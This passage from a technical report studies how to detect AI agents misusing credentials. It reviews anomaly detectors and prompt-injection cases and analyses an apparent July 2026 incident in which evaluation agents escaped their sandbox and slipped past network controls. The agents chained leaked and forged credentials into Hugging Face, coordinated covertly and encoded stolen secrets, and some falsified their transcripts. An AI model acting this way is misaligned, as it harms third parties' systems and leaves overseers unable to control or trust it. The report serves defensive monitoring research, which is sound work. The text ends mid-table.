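Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a real system, a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities, where it caught 132 of the 140 abnormal sequences from the company's red team. In one attack, instructions hidden in a public repository made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the code. The agent normally follows the same five stages in order, so such a change is easy to spot. An agent that repairs deployments has no fixed order and would probably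 produce unfamiliar sequences constantly. When Zhang and colleagues ran TraceAegis on the more varied ATBench, it caught only 34.6% of unsafe runs.

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from known dangers instead. It represents agents and tools as nodes in a graph, and messages and tool calls as edges. Language models check the nodes and edges for problems such as injected instructions, and the system compares each path with a library of attack paths that a language model drafts and security staff revise. He, Wu and colleagues considered treating every unpredicted path as an attack, but decided that this would raise too many false alarms.

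One of their examples is an email assistant that can reply to messages automatically. An attacker's email makes it send a false reply, and the path runs from the inbox through two agents to the outgoing mail tool. An ordinary automatic reply takes the same path, so SentinelAgent has to examine the messages' content to tell the two apart. He and colleagues report that it detected the attacks in this case and a second one, but give no detection or false positive rates.

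### Chains that cross sessions

Scoring one workflow at a time can miss a chain that an attacker spreads over several requests. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives an example of four sessions that could each pass for ordinary work. An agent lists files in the first, reads a configuration file in the second, summarises the file's credentials in the third and sends a "report" outside the company in the fourth.

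Azarafrooz built a benchmark of such attacks and tested language models as detectors. One detector judged each session separately, and another received the full log of incoming messages at once. Their detection rates were about half as high for attacks visible only across sessions as for attacks diluted with harmless messages. The full log fit easily within the model's context window, so the second detector failed because it didn't pick out the relevant messages. A detector that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments did better than both. These early results come from 54 scenarios in each set, one family of models and unrefined prompts.

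A graph that extends across sessions could supply the missing links. *AgentLoupe* (2026) links sessions through the operating system's kernel, which labels everything an agent's actions produce. In one test, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance. In a later session, an agent opened the file and ran the command in it. The file still carried the first session's label, so AgentLoupe could connect the two sessions. In another test, an agent wrote a script that the system's scheduler ran later, and the script opened a connection for an attacker. The harness's log would have missed that connection. AgentLoupe passes the linked activity to a language model to judge. The paper's evaluation consists of these two cases.

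*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) comes closest to describing a credential attack. The design assigns each tool call to one of six attack stages and looks for suspicious progress within a window of ten calls. In one scenario, an agent lists its tools, reads secrets from its environment, reads its SSH settings and posts the results to an outside address. ChainWatch would warn at the second call and block the fourth. But Narayan and colleagues have not built it, and they chose the values in the scenario by hand. They say no existing benchmark has the labelled sequences needed to test it.

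### Anomaly detection for agent identities

Companies can already buy anomaly detection for agents from the vendors that manage their identities. According to Microsoft's documentation for Entra ID Protection, part of its widely used corporate directory, the service learns a baseline for each agent and then looks for departures from it. It has six detections:

- the agent tries to reach resources it doesn't usually access;
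- it signs in more often than usual;
- it tries and fails to reach something it isn't authorised to use;
- it signs in on behalf of a user whose own account Microsoft considers risky;
- its activity matches a known attack pattern;
- an administrator confirms that someone has compromised it.

An administrator can set the directory to block high-risk agents automatically. But all six detections run offline, after the activity, so a fast agent may already have finished. The service also covers only agents with their own identity in Microsoft's system. If such an agent finds an administrator's password and signs in with it, the directory will record a login by the administrator, and the activity recorded under the agent's own identity will still match its baseline.

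The fourth detection does carry suspicion across one hop, from a user to an agent, which is a small step towards tracking the originating principal.

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a different approach for agents on Google's platform. Most of its detectors, which are still in preview, look for one suspicious event, such as a command that searches for private keys. Another flags an agent that fetches a service account's token from the metadata server, the local service that supplies software with credentials. Google rates this low severity by default, presumably because legitimate programs do it constantly. If an agent looks up its own service account's permissions, the severity is low if the request was authorised and high if it wasn't.

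Google Cloud also lists a detection called "Anomalous Multistep Service Account Delegation", with versions for administering AI services and for accessing their data. One service account can have permission to act as another, which can then act as a third. An unusual chain like this is the nearest commercial equivalent of a path with several credential switches. It should leave a record because each account obtains its access through the platform. An agent that copies a static key from a file and uses it directly would leave no such chain.

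### Comparison and the missing credential test

| Detector | Unit scored | Use of credentials | Multi-hop reach | False positive rate | Benign data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | Workflow | None | Across tools and agents | 0.89% of workflows | Text game, simulated experiments and mock shop |
| Agent-Sentry | Action | Only as values in arguments | Through data flow in one run | 3.6% of runs on its own benchmark, 35.6% on public tasks | Simulated agents with mostly machine-written tasks |
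| TraceAegis | Workflow | None | Along sequences of tool calls | About 3% and 7% of workflows | Simulated clinic and purchasing agents |
| SentinelAgent | Agent, message and path | Checks permission to use tools | Across agents | Not reported | Two example systems |
| ChainWatch | Window of ten calls | Credentials in arguments raise suspicion | Across tools in one session | Not built | None |
| Microsoft Entra | Agent identity | Sign-ins under that identity | From a risky user to an agent | Not reported | Each customer's own activity |
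| Google Cloud | Mostly single events | Searches for keys, token requests and delegation | Delegation between service accounts | Not reported | Activity on Google's platform |

None of these sources reports a detection rate for the chain that matters most here, in which an agent obtains a credential outside its delegation and uses it to reach a new system. ChainWatch's scenario and Azarafrooz's example both end when the credentials are sent away, before anyone uses them. The low false positive rates also come from simulated tasks in which agents had little reason to switch credentials.

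In the repair agent example, the agent reads a database administrator's token from the secret store and opens the customer database. Skynet might flag the database query if repairs normally involve no databases, but it would ignore the change of credential. Agent-Sentry might treat the secret store as a trusted source and so give the token an untrusted hop depth of 0. If the tool, rather than the agent, attached the token, the token wouldn't appear among the arguments. Microsoft's baseline would show the agent reading a secret if the store uses the same directory, but would show nothing unusual under the agent's name after that.

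## Why legitimate agent work looks like an attack

Path scoring works when an intruder's path differs from those of normal users. At Dropbox it usually did, because employees mostly logged in as themselves and went straight to the machine they wanted. Agents explore, work around errors and borrow credentials, much as an intruder does. The main objection to scoring their paths is that a detector sensitive enough to catch misuse would give analysts far too many alerts about ordinary work.

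### Features that agents and intruders share

| Sign of an intruder | Ordinary agent work with the same sign |
|---|---|
| Many hops | A repair that involves a ticket, a build log, a secret store, a repository and a cluster |
| First-time access | The first repair of a service that has never failed before |
| A burst of discovery | Listing files, processes and services on an unfamiliar system |
| Retries after a refusal | Trying a second tool when the first one fails |
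| Secrets read from files or the environment | Loading the token that a deployment needs |
| A change of identity | Updating production through a service account |

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of detections on customers' machines in June 2026. In one case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download Python from its official site using certutil, a Windows certificate tool that intruders often use for downloads. Sophos' product blocked it. Codex tried several variations over ten minutes, then switched to bitsadmin, another built-in tool that intruders favour, and the product blocked that too. In another case, a browsing add-on for agents decrypted sensitive data stored by the browser. Sophos considers this activity almost certainly harmless.

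Some agents retry by design. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that blocks risky actions by the coding agent Claude Code, then gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. But one of Anthropic's examples of misuse also starts with a refusal. An agent got an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. A detector that records only a refusal followed by another attempt can't distinguish an agent trying a safer method from one trying a stronger credential.

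Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, measured this kind of overlap. In the attack, someone plants a value in an agent's memory, and the agent later recalls it and sends an email to the attacker. In tests of 13 models, the same sequence of recalling something and then sending an email appeared in 24.7% to 57.6% of benign runs. A model's tendency to produce the sequence had almost no correlation with how often attacks succeeded. Leong withdrew an earlier recommendation to use the sequence as a first filter, and now describes it as a precondition of the attack, not evidence of malice.

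### How often agents trigger alerts

Nobody appears to have published the share of ordinary agent workflows that trigger a security rule. The closest measurement is in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026), which reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from many organisations. About 73,000 of them (0.43%) involved AI tools, and the monthly number of AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026.

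Fishbein classified 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise and 5.8% as genuine risks, such as an agent running with its permission prompts turned off. Only 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, were real attacks. These were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, and none was a compromise caused by an organisation's own agent.

Lateral movement rules contributed to the noise, and one of them, at a single customer, produced 55% of all critical alerts. It treated the use of Expand.exe, a Windows program, as a sign of an intruder copying tools between machines, when a coding agent was only setting up its shell. Across the noisiest rules, 77% to 99% of alerts came from benign activity.

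Most of these rules predate agents, so improved rules might perform much better. Fishbein's employer, Intezer, also sells software that sorts alerts. Any misuse that its investigators mistook for ordinary work would count as noise. Most importantly, the figures exclude workflows that raised no alert, so they can't give a false positive rate per workflow.

In Sophos's data, counted by machine, rules about credential access accounted for 56.2% of blocks and rules about running programs for 28.8%, but Sophos also doesn't report how many machines ran agents without a block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer included at least one blocked action. That figure combines correct blocks with false ones, and it comes from a permission check, not a security rule.

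### Scoring a repair and two misuses

Consider the checkout repair again, including the refused update that led the agent to the secret store. Two misused runs could cross exactly the same systems:

- **Payments change:** The agent decides that checkout needs memory that the payments service is using. It lowers the limit for payments and applies the change with deploy-bot's token, although the company allowed it to use that account only for checkout.
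- **Hijacked repair:** Hidden text in ticket 812 makes the agent add a line to checkout's configuration that sends customers' card details to an attacker.

Suppose the company calculates a rarity score from records of 100 repairs, including the one under examination. Every repair included reads of a ticket and a build log, so those calls add no surprise. A refusal occurred in 25 repairs (2 bits), a read of deploy-bot's token in 50 (1 bit) and a change to a deployment file in 50 (1 bit). Checkout has never failed before, so only one repair included an update to it (6.6 bits). Payments fails often, and 20 repairs included an update to it (2.3 bits).

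| Feature | Approved repair | Payments change | Hijacked repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems crossed | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Retry after a refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret read | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change of identity | To deploy-bot | To deploy-bot | To deploy-bot |
| First update of this service | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rarity score | 10.6 bits | 6.3 bits | 10.6 bits |
| Credential used within the delegation | Yes | No | Yes |
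| Service named in the request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Source of the new setting | Build log | Agent's own decision | Hidden text in the ticket |

The rarity score ranks the payments change as the least suspicious of the three. A detector can still distinguish it from the approved repair by checking the company's instructions to see whether the delegation covers that use of the token and whether the request mentions the service.

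Neither comparison helps detect the hijacked repair. Only the source of the setting differs, and that is weak evidence because a colleague could legitimately put the correct memory limit in the ticket. A detector would have to examine what the new line does.

Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) make the more general point in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* that a detector has to treat a legitimate action and a malicious one the same way if they look identical in the data it receives. They studied attacks on an agent's own memory, instructions and configuration, some of which the agent has to update in normal use. The operating system could record which process changed which file, but not whether the change was legitimate. Detectors that covered many kinds of attack also flagged a substantial share of legitimate activity, and more selective detectors covered only some of the attacks.

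### The base-rate problem for agents

Suppose a company's agents handle 10,000 workflows a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, or about one every ten days. A detector catches 95% of the harmful workflows and wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones. On an average day it raises:

- 10,000 × 0.00001 × 0.95 = 0.095 true alerts;
- 9,999.9 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alerts.

About one alert in 1,050 is real. If each alert took ten minutes to check, analysts would spend nearly 17 hours a day on them and find one misused workflow every ten or eleven days.

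For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000 workflows. Such a low rate would be difficult to confirm, because a detector that raises no false alarms in a test of n benign workflows could still plausibly have a true false positive rate as high as 3/n. Skynet's test had 562 benign workflows, whereas the company would need about 316,000 without a single false alarm, which is roughly a month of its agents' work.

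Checking individual steps makes the problem worse because each step is another opportunity for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of steps and its errors are independent, it flags a workflow of n steps with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports false positive rates for detectors that scan each tool result for prompt injection. One detector flagged 0.9% of benign results and would stop 3.1% of tasks. Another flagged 30.1% and would stop 69.1%, although it had flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages. Its low false positive rate on other text did not predict its performance on agents' work.

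### Baselines that change overnight

A person's habits usually change gradually, but a company can change the behaviour of all its agents at once by installing a new model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example from OpenAI's own use. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached a limit in their restricted environment. A new model designed for long tasks often kept trying, including by looking for ways around the limit.

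If only 2% of workflows include a second attempt after a refusal, a detector might reasonably treat one as unusual. If a new model raises that share to 20%, a company running 10,000 workflows a day would have 2,000 of them instead of 200, and the additional ones might all be harmless. Retraining the detector on the new behaviour would reduce the alerts, but it could also cause the detector to treat a newly common kind of overstepping as normal.

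New prompts, tools and settings can also change an agent's sequence of calls, even if the model and the task stay the same. In August 2026, Anthropic began making its automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Where a session would previously have paused for a person's approval, the check may now refuse the action, and the agent may look for another way to do the task.

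Two runs of the same agent on the same task can also differ. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 19 tasks ten times on each of six models. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so the differences came from the models. Yagubyan compared the order of tool calls using edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Two five-call runs that differ by one substituted tool have a similarity of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

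The average similarity was 0.87 for the order of the tools but 0.69 for their arguments. Argument similarity was 0.52 for vague requests and 0.72 for specific ones. The models were older, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so current figures may differ. But *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani and Chong, 2026) also reports that agents starting from identical states may call different tools or follow different strategies.

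A path detector can't distinguish the approved repair from the payments change by the order of tools, which is fairly stable between runs but the same in both cases. The two differ in an argument, the name of the service, which is harder to use because arguments vary much more between benign runs. Unusual sequences may also indicate incompetence more often than malice. In Yagubyan's tests, groups of runs with consistent tool sequences completed 90.2% of tasks correctly, compared with 61.2% for less consistent groups.

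A company could replay past requests with a new model before deploying it and use the results as a rough first baseline. OpenAI warns that its own replays don't always lead the model to the same action, partly because of randomness and partly because it can't perfectly reconstruct the original environment.

### Watching outcomes

An agent's path can be consistent with both legitimate work and an attack. In July 2026, for example, the security company Elastic recorded a Claude Code session on a developer's Mac. The session repeatedly checked a login page at a temporary public address, sent a username and password, and downloaded spending figures. It also opened a tunnel that made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet, and installed background jobs to keep the tunnel open.

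An intruder might do all this to steal data and keep a way back in, or a developer might do it to use a private dashboard from elsewhere. Elastic doesn't choose between these explanations, and advises analysts to record both when the evidence supports both.

Elastic's general advice on alerts is not to trust or distrust everything an agent starts. It recommends that defenders silence routine activity, such as repeated package installations on a build server, based on which process started it and what the machine is for. Even for approved agents, it recommends keeping alerts for important outcomes such as access to credentials, unusual network destinations and changes that let a program survive a restart.

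Elastic sells the product that contains these rules, and it gives no false positive rate for them. The advice would probably remove many of the alerts that Fishbein describes, such as those caused by installers. However, many harmless actions also have alarming outcomes. Fishbein found an agent that copied every secret in a Mac's password store to a temporary file to read one token. Claude Code also reads its own login token from that store, and Elastic notes that this behaviour is documented.

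In the repair example, all three runs read a secret and change production, so a rule based on outcomes would flag all of them or none. Outcomes are more useful for deciding which hops to examine than for judging whether they were legitimate.

### Separate baselines for each task

A detector could compare each run only with runs of the same kind of work, such as repairs or sales reports. Zhang and colleagues found that Skynet, which uses clusters for a similar purpose, detected far fewer bad runs without them. The benefit may be smaller when attacks and legitimate work use the same operations. Chen and colleagues gave their detectors separate baselines for different kinds of agent work and saw only a modest improvement.

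Splitting the data also leaves less of it for each baseline. Suppose a company has 100,000 past workflows and sets its threshold at the highest benign score. With one baseline, it should expect about 0.1 false alarms a day among 10,000 new workflows. With 150 equal baselines of about 667 workflows, each with its own threshold, it should expect about 15 a day, though the separate thresholds would also catch more misuse.

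The right baseline may not exist. The payments change would stand out from past checkout repairs, but there are none because checkout has never failed before. The change looks normal when compared with all past repairs.

### Comparing the path with the request

The user's request is often better evidence of what is normal than other workflows are. In Anthropic's automatic check, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then decides whether the user authorised the next action. It doesn't read tool results, which may contain injected instructions, or the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow an action it should block.

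The check starts with a fast filter, which flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. A slower second stage reasons about each flagged call, and it reduced the false positive rate to 0.4%. When Anthropic removed the user's messages and kept only the tool calls, the check missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for, so the user's messages do help it avoid false alarms.

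However, the full check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The same problem would arise if a user asked the repair agent to "do whatever checkout needs".

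A false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call is also too high for alerts that a person has to read. If errors were independent, a workflow with 50 such calls would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, or about 1,800 flagged workflows a day at the example company. Anthropic can tolerate this rate because the agent usually has to retry only once after a false block.

Much lower alert rates are possible. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over five months and tens of millions of runs, or fewer than one per 10,000 runs. Many of those alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but it is unknown how many incidents both the monitor and employees missed. The low alert rate is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much misuse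 the monitor catches.

### Declared plans

An agent could list the systems, credentials and changes it expects to need before it starts. The detector would then score departures from the plan instead of from past behaviour. This would handle a rare but legitimate repair well, because the plan would include the first update of checkout.

People also seem to read plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, so the difference doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous credential.

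Choosing when the repair agent should submit its plan is difficult. Before it reads the build log, it doesn't know that the problem is a memory limit, so it can only offer a vague plan. If it waits until it has read the ticket and the log, hidden instructions in the ticket may already have influenced the plan. The company could require approval for each revision, but frequent revisions would bring back the interruptions that the plan was meant to avoid.

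### Credentials for each task

A company can also issue the agent a new token for each task. For ticket 812, the token might permit updates only to checkout and expire after an hour. The cluster would then reject the payments change. Elastic likewise recommends short-lived identities for software that processes untrusted data.

This reduces false alarms and also removes some dangerous paths altogether. But someone has to choose the permissions, and an agent may choose badly. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control. The automatic check blocked the grant because the role didn't match the request.

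Narrow tokens also cause more refusals when an ordinary task needs unexpected access. A detector that treats refusals as suspicious could therefore raise more false alarms after the company tightens permissions. The company also has to retire old static keys, which would otherwise bypass the new restrictions.

### Scoring only paths that leave the delegation

The company could ignore every path that stays within the recorded delegation, even if it is rare, and score only the rest for rarity. It would then score the payments change but not the approved repair.

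Suppose 200 of the 10,000 daily workflows are harmless but go outside the recorded delegation, mostly because the record is incomplete. They will often score high because they are unusual, so suppose the detector flags 10% of them. That is 20 false alarms a day instead of 100. If half of all harmful workflows also go outside the delegation and the detector catches 95% of those, about one alert in 420 is real, up from one in 1,050. However, the detector now catches fewer than half of all harmful workflows.

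A cruder boundary can do much worse. Leong tried one for emails that used information about the recipient and treated unfamiliar recipients as unauthorised. It flagged all 129 legitimate messages to people outside the organisation. Combining it with the sequence of recalling and then sending still flagged 45%.

Explicit rules have produced more promising results. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that explicit rules improved detection and reduced false alarms. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tested monitors that check an agent's actions against written rules, such as obtaining consent before using someone's data. The monitors raised no false alarms on 200 benign conversations, 50 in each of four case studies. But a test of that size can't rule out a false positive rate of about 1.5%, which would mean 150 false alarms a day at the example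 company.

Even a complete record would not reveal the hijacked repair, because the repair uses only credentials and systems covered by the delegation. Chen and colleagues also distinguish attacks that cross an enforceable boundary from attacks that misuse the agent's legitimate access. For the second kind, the company needs to check the content of the change, for example through a code review in which a reviewer asks why a memory fix sends card details to an outside address.

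## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI agents chaining credentials to reach systems they were not meant to access. OpenAI and Hugging Face both published detailed accounts, and outside researchers had access to more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts. The record is detailed enough to check, hop by hop, where path scoring would probably have raised an alert.

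### An evaluation that left its test environment

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company turned off some safeguards to measure its models' maximum capabilities. The agents worked in isolated environments without direct internet access, though they could fetch software from an internal package server. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the work, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release.

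The intrusion is therefore poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would do something similar, though it is much better evidence of what a chain of tools and credentials looks like in logs. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could cut the models' tendency to break into outside systems by more than 99% compared with the test's lighter instructions.

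The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to develop a working attack on a piece of software. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Hugging Face concluded that the agents broke in to steal the solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

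The agents were also supposed to be isolated from each other, but they discovered they could leave notes on the package server. About 1,200 of them used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. Investigators combined Hugging Face's own logs with some they had retrieved from the agents' base at another company, according to Hugging Face's summary, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Activity rose from 1,135 actions on 10 July to 7,677 on 11 July, when the agents got inside, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the full timeline by the IT company noze.

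### The chain of credentials

The table covers the main route but not how each break-in worked. Times are in UTC. Most come from OpenAI, but those for the node, the first VPN connection and the other clusters come from noze. The last column is an inference from what such systems normally record.

| July | Boundary crossed | Credential used | Whose it was | Log that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
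| 8th, 00:06 | Test environment → internet | None reported | – | OpenAI's package server and network logs |
| 9th, 08:30 | Internet → a container at Modal, a cloud provider | None required | – | The Modal customer's application log |
| 9th, 18:59 | Internet → a storage account at "Organization 1" | Leaked login | A user of that service | Organization 1's access log |
| 11th, 04:35 | Internet → Hugging Face's public platform | Leaked user token | A Hugging Face user | Hugging Face's API log |
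| 11th, 04:38 | Public platform → production worker | The worker's own account | Hugging Face | Data-processing log |
| 11th, by 19:53 | Worker → the machine it ran on (the node) | The node's cloud credentials | Hugging Face | Cloud and cluster audit logs |
| 11th, 21:23 | Node → company VPN | VPN key | Hugging Face | VPN log |
| 11th, 22:43 | One cluster → several others | Shared connector account | Hugging Face's cluster access tool | Access tool and cluster audit logs |
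| 12th, 09:50 | Modal container → internal file storage | Forged token | Nobody; the agents signed it with Hugging Face's key | Storage log |
| 12th, 22:59 | Modal container → VPN → private source code | VPN key and code-hosting credential | Hugging Face's automation | VPN and code host logs |

The worker in the middle of the table is a program that automatically processes datasets that users upload. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset, and the worker returned its own secrets. From 16:07 that day, the agents could run commands on such workers, and they eventually did so on 41.

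The connector account was the most valuable credential in the chain. According to noze, a configuration error had given it full administrator rights on several clusters. Unlike in the payroll break-in, the attacker therefore did not have to steal a credential from an administrator.

The Hugging Face and OpenAI timelines sometimes disagree. For example, Hugging Face's timeline has an agent running commands as root in the Modal container from 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI's puts the first confirmed command there at 08:30 and the first confirmed root access at 11:34. The companies may have relied on different logs or observed different agents. A detector that joined their records by time alone could easily get the order of events wrong.

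### Applying the two-property test

Applied to agents, Hopper's two properties are the use of a credential outside the delegation and access to a resource that the originating principal could not reach. For OpenAI, the originating principal is the evaluation run, and its delegation covers the assigned target and the package server. Hugging Face had no way to know about the run, so the path in its logs begins with the user whose token the agents had found.

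The results below are reconstructed from the published accounts. Nobody appears to have run a path detector on the logs, and neither company has published the benign baseline needed to calculate real scores. The rarity column is therefore a judgement about how often each hop would occur in ordinary work.

| Hop | Credential outside the delegation | New access | Likely rarity | Who could have had an alert |
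|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test environment → internet | No | Yes | Low | Nobody |
| Internet → Modal container | No | Yes | High | Nobody |
| Internet → Organization 1 | Yes | Yes | High | OpenAI |
| Internet → Hugging Face's platform | Yes, but not in Hugging Face's logs | Yes, but not in Hugging Face's logs | Low | OpenAI |
| Platform → worker | No | Yes | High | Nobody |
| Worker → node | Yes | Yes | Medium | Hugging Face, if its logs separate the worker from the node |
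| Node → VPN | Yes | Yes | High | Hugging Face |
| One cluster → several others | Yes | Yes | High | Hugging Face |
| Modal container → file storage | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Hugging Face, if it checks who issued the token |
| Modal container → source code | Yes | Yes | High | Hugging Face |

OpenAI's first alert would have come at 18:59 on 9 July, when an agent used the leaked login at Organization 1, almost 34 hours before Hugging Face's worker exposed its first secrets. But OpenAI would have needed to score the harness's record of tool calls and recognise that the login didn't belong to the task.

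Hugging Face's first fairly certain alert would have come at 21:23 on 11 July, when the agents used the VPN key. By then the agents had been running commands on Hugging Face's workers for five hours. The alert would still have been useful because it would have come before they used the connector account and about 41 hours before the last recorded action.

The earlier hop from the worker to the node is harder to judge. A node uses its own credentials constantly, so a request under the node's name from the node's address looks normal unless the log also shows which program made it. This is similar to one of Hopper's unclear paths.

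Both properties were absent or incomplete in three important hops. The agents left the test environment without using anyone else's credential, so a detector that required both properties would have missed the escape. These agents had no legitimate reason to access the open internet, so a simpler rule that alerts on any new access across such a boundary would have worked better.

The forged token was cryptographically valid, and the agents could choose what it contained. If it named the owner of a file, the storage log would show that person reading their own file, with no credential switch and no new access. The best clue would be that Hugging Face's token service had no record of issuing the token.

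A detector that copied Hopper's exemptions could have missed even more, because Hopper exempts some uses of approved service accounts and nearly every credential the agents used inside Hugging Face belonged to software.

### What rarity scoring would add

Suppose Hugging Face had 90 days of history in which no dataset worker's path had continued to the VPN, another cluster or the source code. By Latte's daily count, each of those three hops would score the maximum of 6.5 bits, and the path would rank at or near the top. It might share that place with many harmless paths, as the tester's path did in Latte's own evaluation. Separating them would then require the credential switches.

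Rarity would be less useful at the start of the chain, because Hugging Face's users upload datasets all the time. The agents also sent commands to the compromised workers through a public Hugging Face dataset, which a script on each worker checked every five seconds. Each worker therefore made 17,280 of these requests a day, and reading datasets was already its normal job. A detector that counted raw events could soon have treated this connection as one of the most ordinary on the network.

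OpenAI's baseline was contaminated. Its table of events shows agents posting notes to each other on 12 May and using the package server to reach outside hosts on 26 May. A detector trained on June's activity would have learned to treat some of this behavior as normal.

ExploitGym agents are supposed to find weaknesses and break into their assigned targets, so the baseline also includes port scans, stolen credentials and attempts to become root. Scoring by rarity won't separate an authorised break-in from an unauthorised one that uses the same techniques. Telling them apart requires a list of the systems each agent may attack.

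### Public credentials and other companies' logs

The agents got their first Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, when one of them found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset. Nobody had stolen the tokens from a machine that Hugging Face could monitor, so there was no theft to detect and no earlier hop to connect to their use. From Hugging Face's side, the path started with a valid user taking a permitted action.

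The chain also crossed the systems of at least four organisations, and none of them had the whole graph. Modal's customer could have seen the agents enter its container, but not where they had come from. Organization 1 had the record of the leaked login. Hugging Face filled in part of the graph only because it retrieved the agents' logs from the Modal container while stopping the intrusion.

People eventually connected the two halves by matching identifiers, much as a graph builder would. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from the Organization 1 account and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account.

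This suggests that companies could connect such chains earlier by sharing fingerprints of stolen credentials, but both would first have to know which credentials to share. At the time, Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the attack, and OpenAI didn't know that its agents were involved.

### Work divided among 700 agents

A path detector follows one actor, but in this intrusion one agent often found a credential and another used it. The agent that discovered the 14 user tokens posted them on the message board. Hours after the worker's secrets were exposed, another evaluation run took a production credential from the board and used it. OpenAI also describes a run that read other agents' results from a public dataset without accessing a compromised worker. Scored alone, that run has a very short path and no credential switch, although it received data from inside Hugging Face.

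Dividing the work also makes each agent look less busy. If the 700 agents had split the 17,600 reconstructed actions equally, each would have taken about 25, which is not unusual for an agent. A limit on the number of actions per workflow might have caught only the busiest agents.

The graph could connect the agents through the message board, since one agent wrote each message and others read it. But if all 1,200 agents had read all of the more than 70,000 messages and files, that would add more than 84 million edges, most of them meaningless. Matching credentials by their keyed hashes would connect the agents more precisely.

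The agents' encoding would have prevented much of that matching. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken. Investigators found the rest after they worked out how the agents had encoded the data.

OpenAI had an advantage that most companies would lack, because its agents were not supposed to communicate at all. Any edge between two runs was a violation, whatever the message said, so a detector could have raised an alert without a baseline. However, many of the runs shared a credential for the package server until early July, so it would have been hard to tell from that server's log which agent wrote a note and which read it.

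The harness's log is not entirely safe either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, making one command appear in place of another, though all the cases they saw were small. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use. The two findings may concern different records, but they are a good reason to build the graph from logs the agent can't edit.

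### What the failed actions add

Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), which quotes Hugging Face's investigators. Even just over half would be about 8,800 failures in four and a half days, or about 80 an hour. A graph of successful logins, like the one Hopper uses, would leave all of them out.

Some of the failures came right before an important step. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them through the package server. Two days later, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a node's credentials and tried to list more of the cluster and read its secrets, but the cluster denied the requests. A detector that kept these denials would have evidence of what the agents were trying to do as well as the access they gained.

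A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that every destructive request the agent sent to the cloud was marked as a dry run, which asks the system to simulate the action without carrying it out. A graph builder that kept only real changes would also drop these requests, even though they show an agent testing what a stolen credential allows it to do.

Ordinary agents also fail and retry, so counting failures by credential or by target would probably be more useful than counting them by agent. Eighty failures an hour spread over hundreds of agents is less than one per agent, but a single worker's account that suddenly collects dozens of refusals from services it has never used is much more suspicious. Failures inside the Modal container would not have reached Hugging Face's logs.

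### How the companies found out

The published accounts describe five occasions on which somebody noticed something.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | OpenAI staff saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access | None described |
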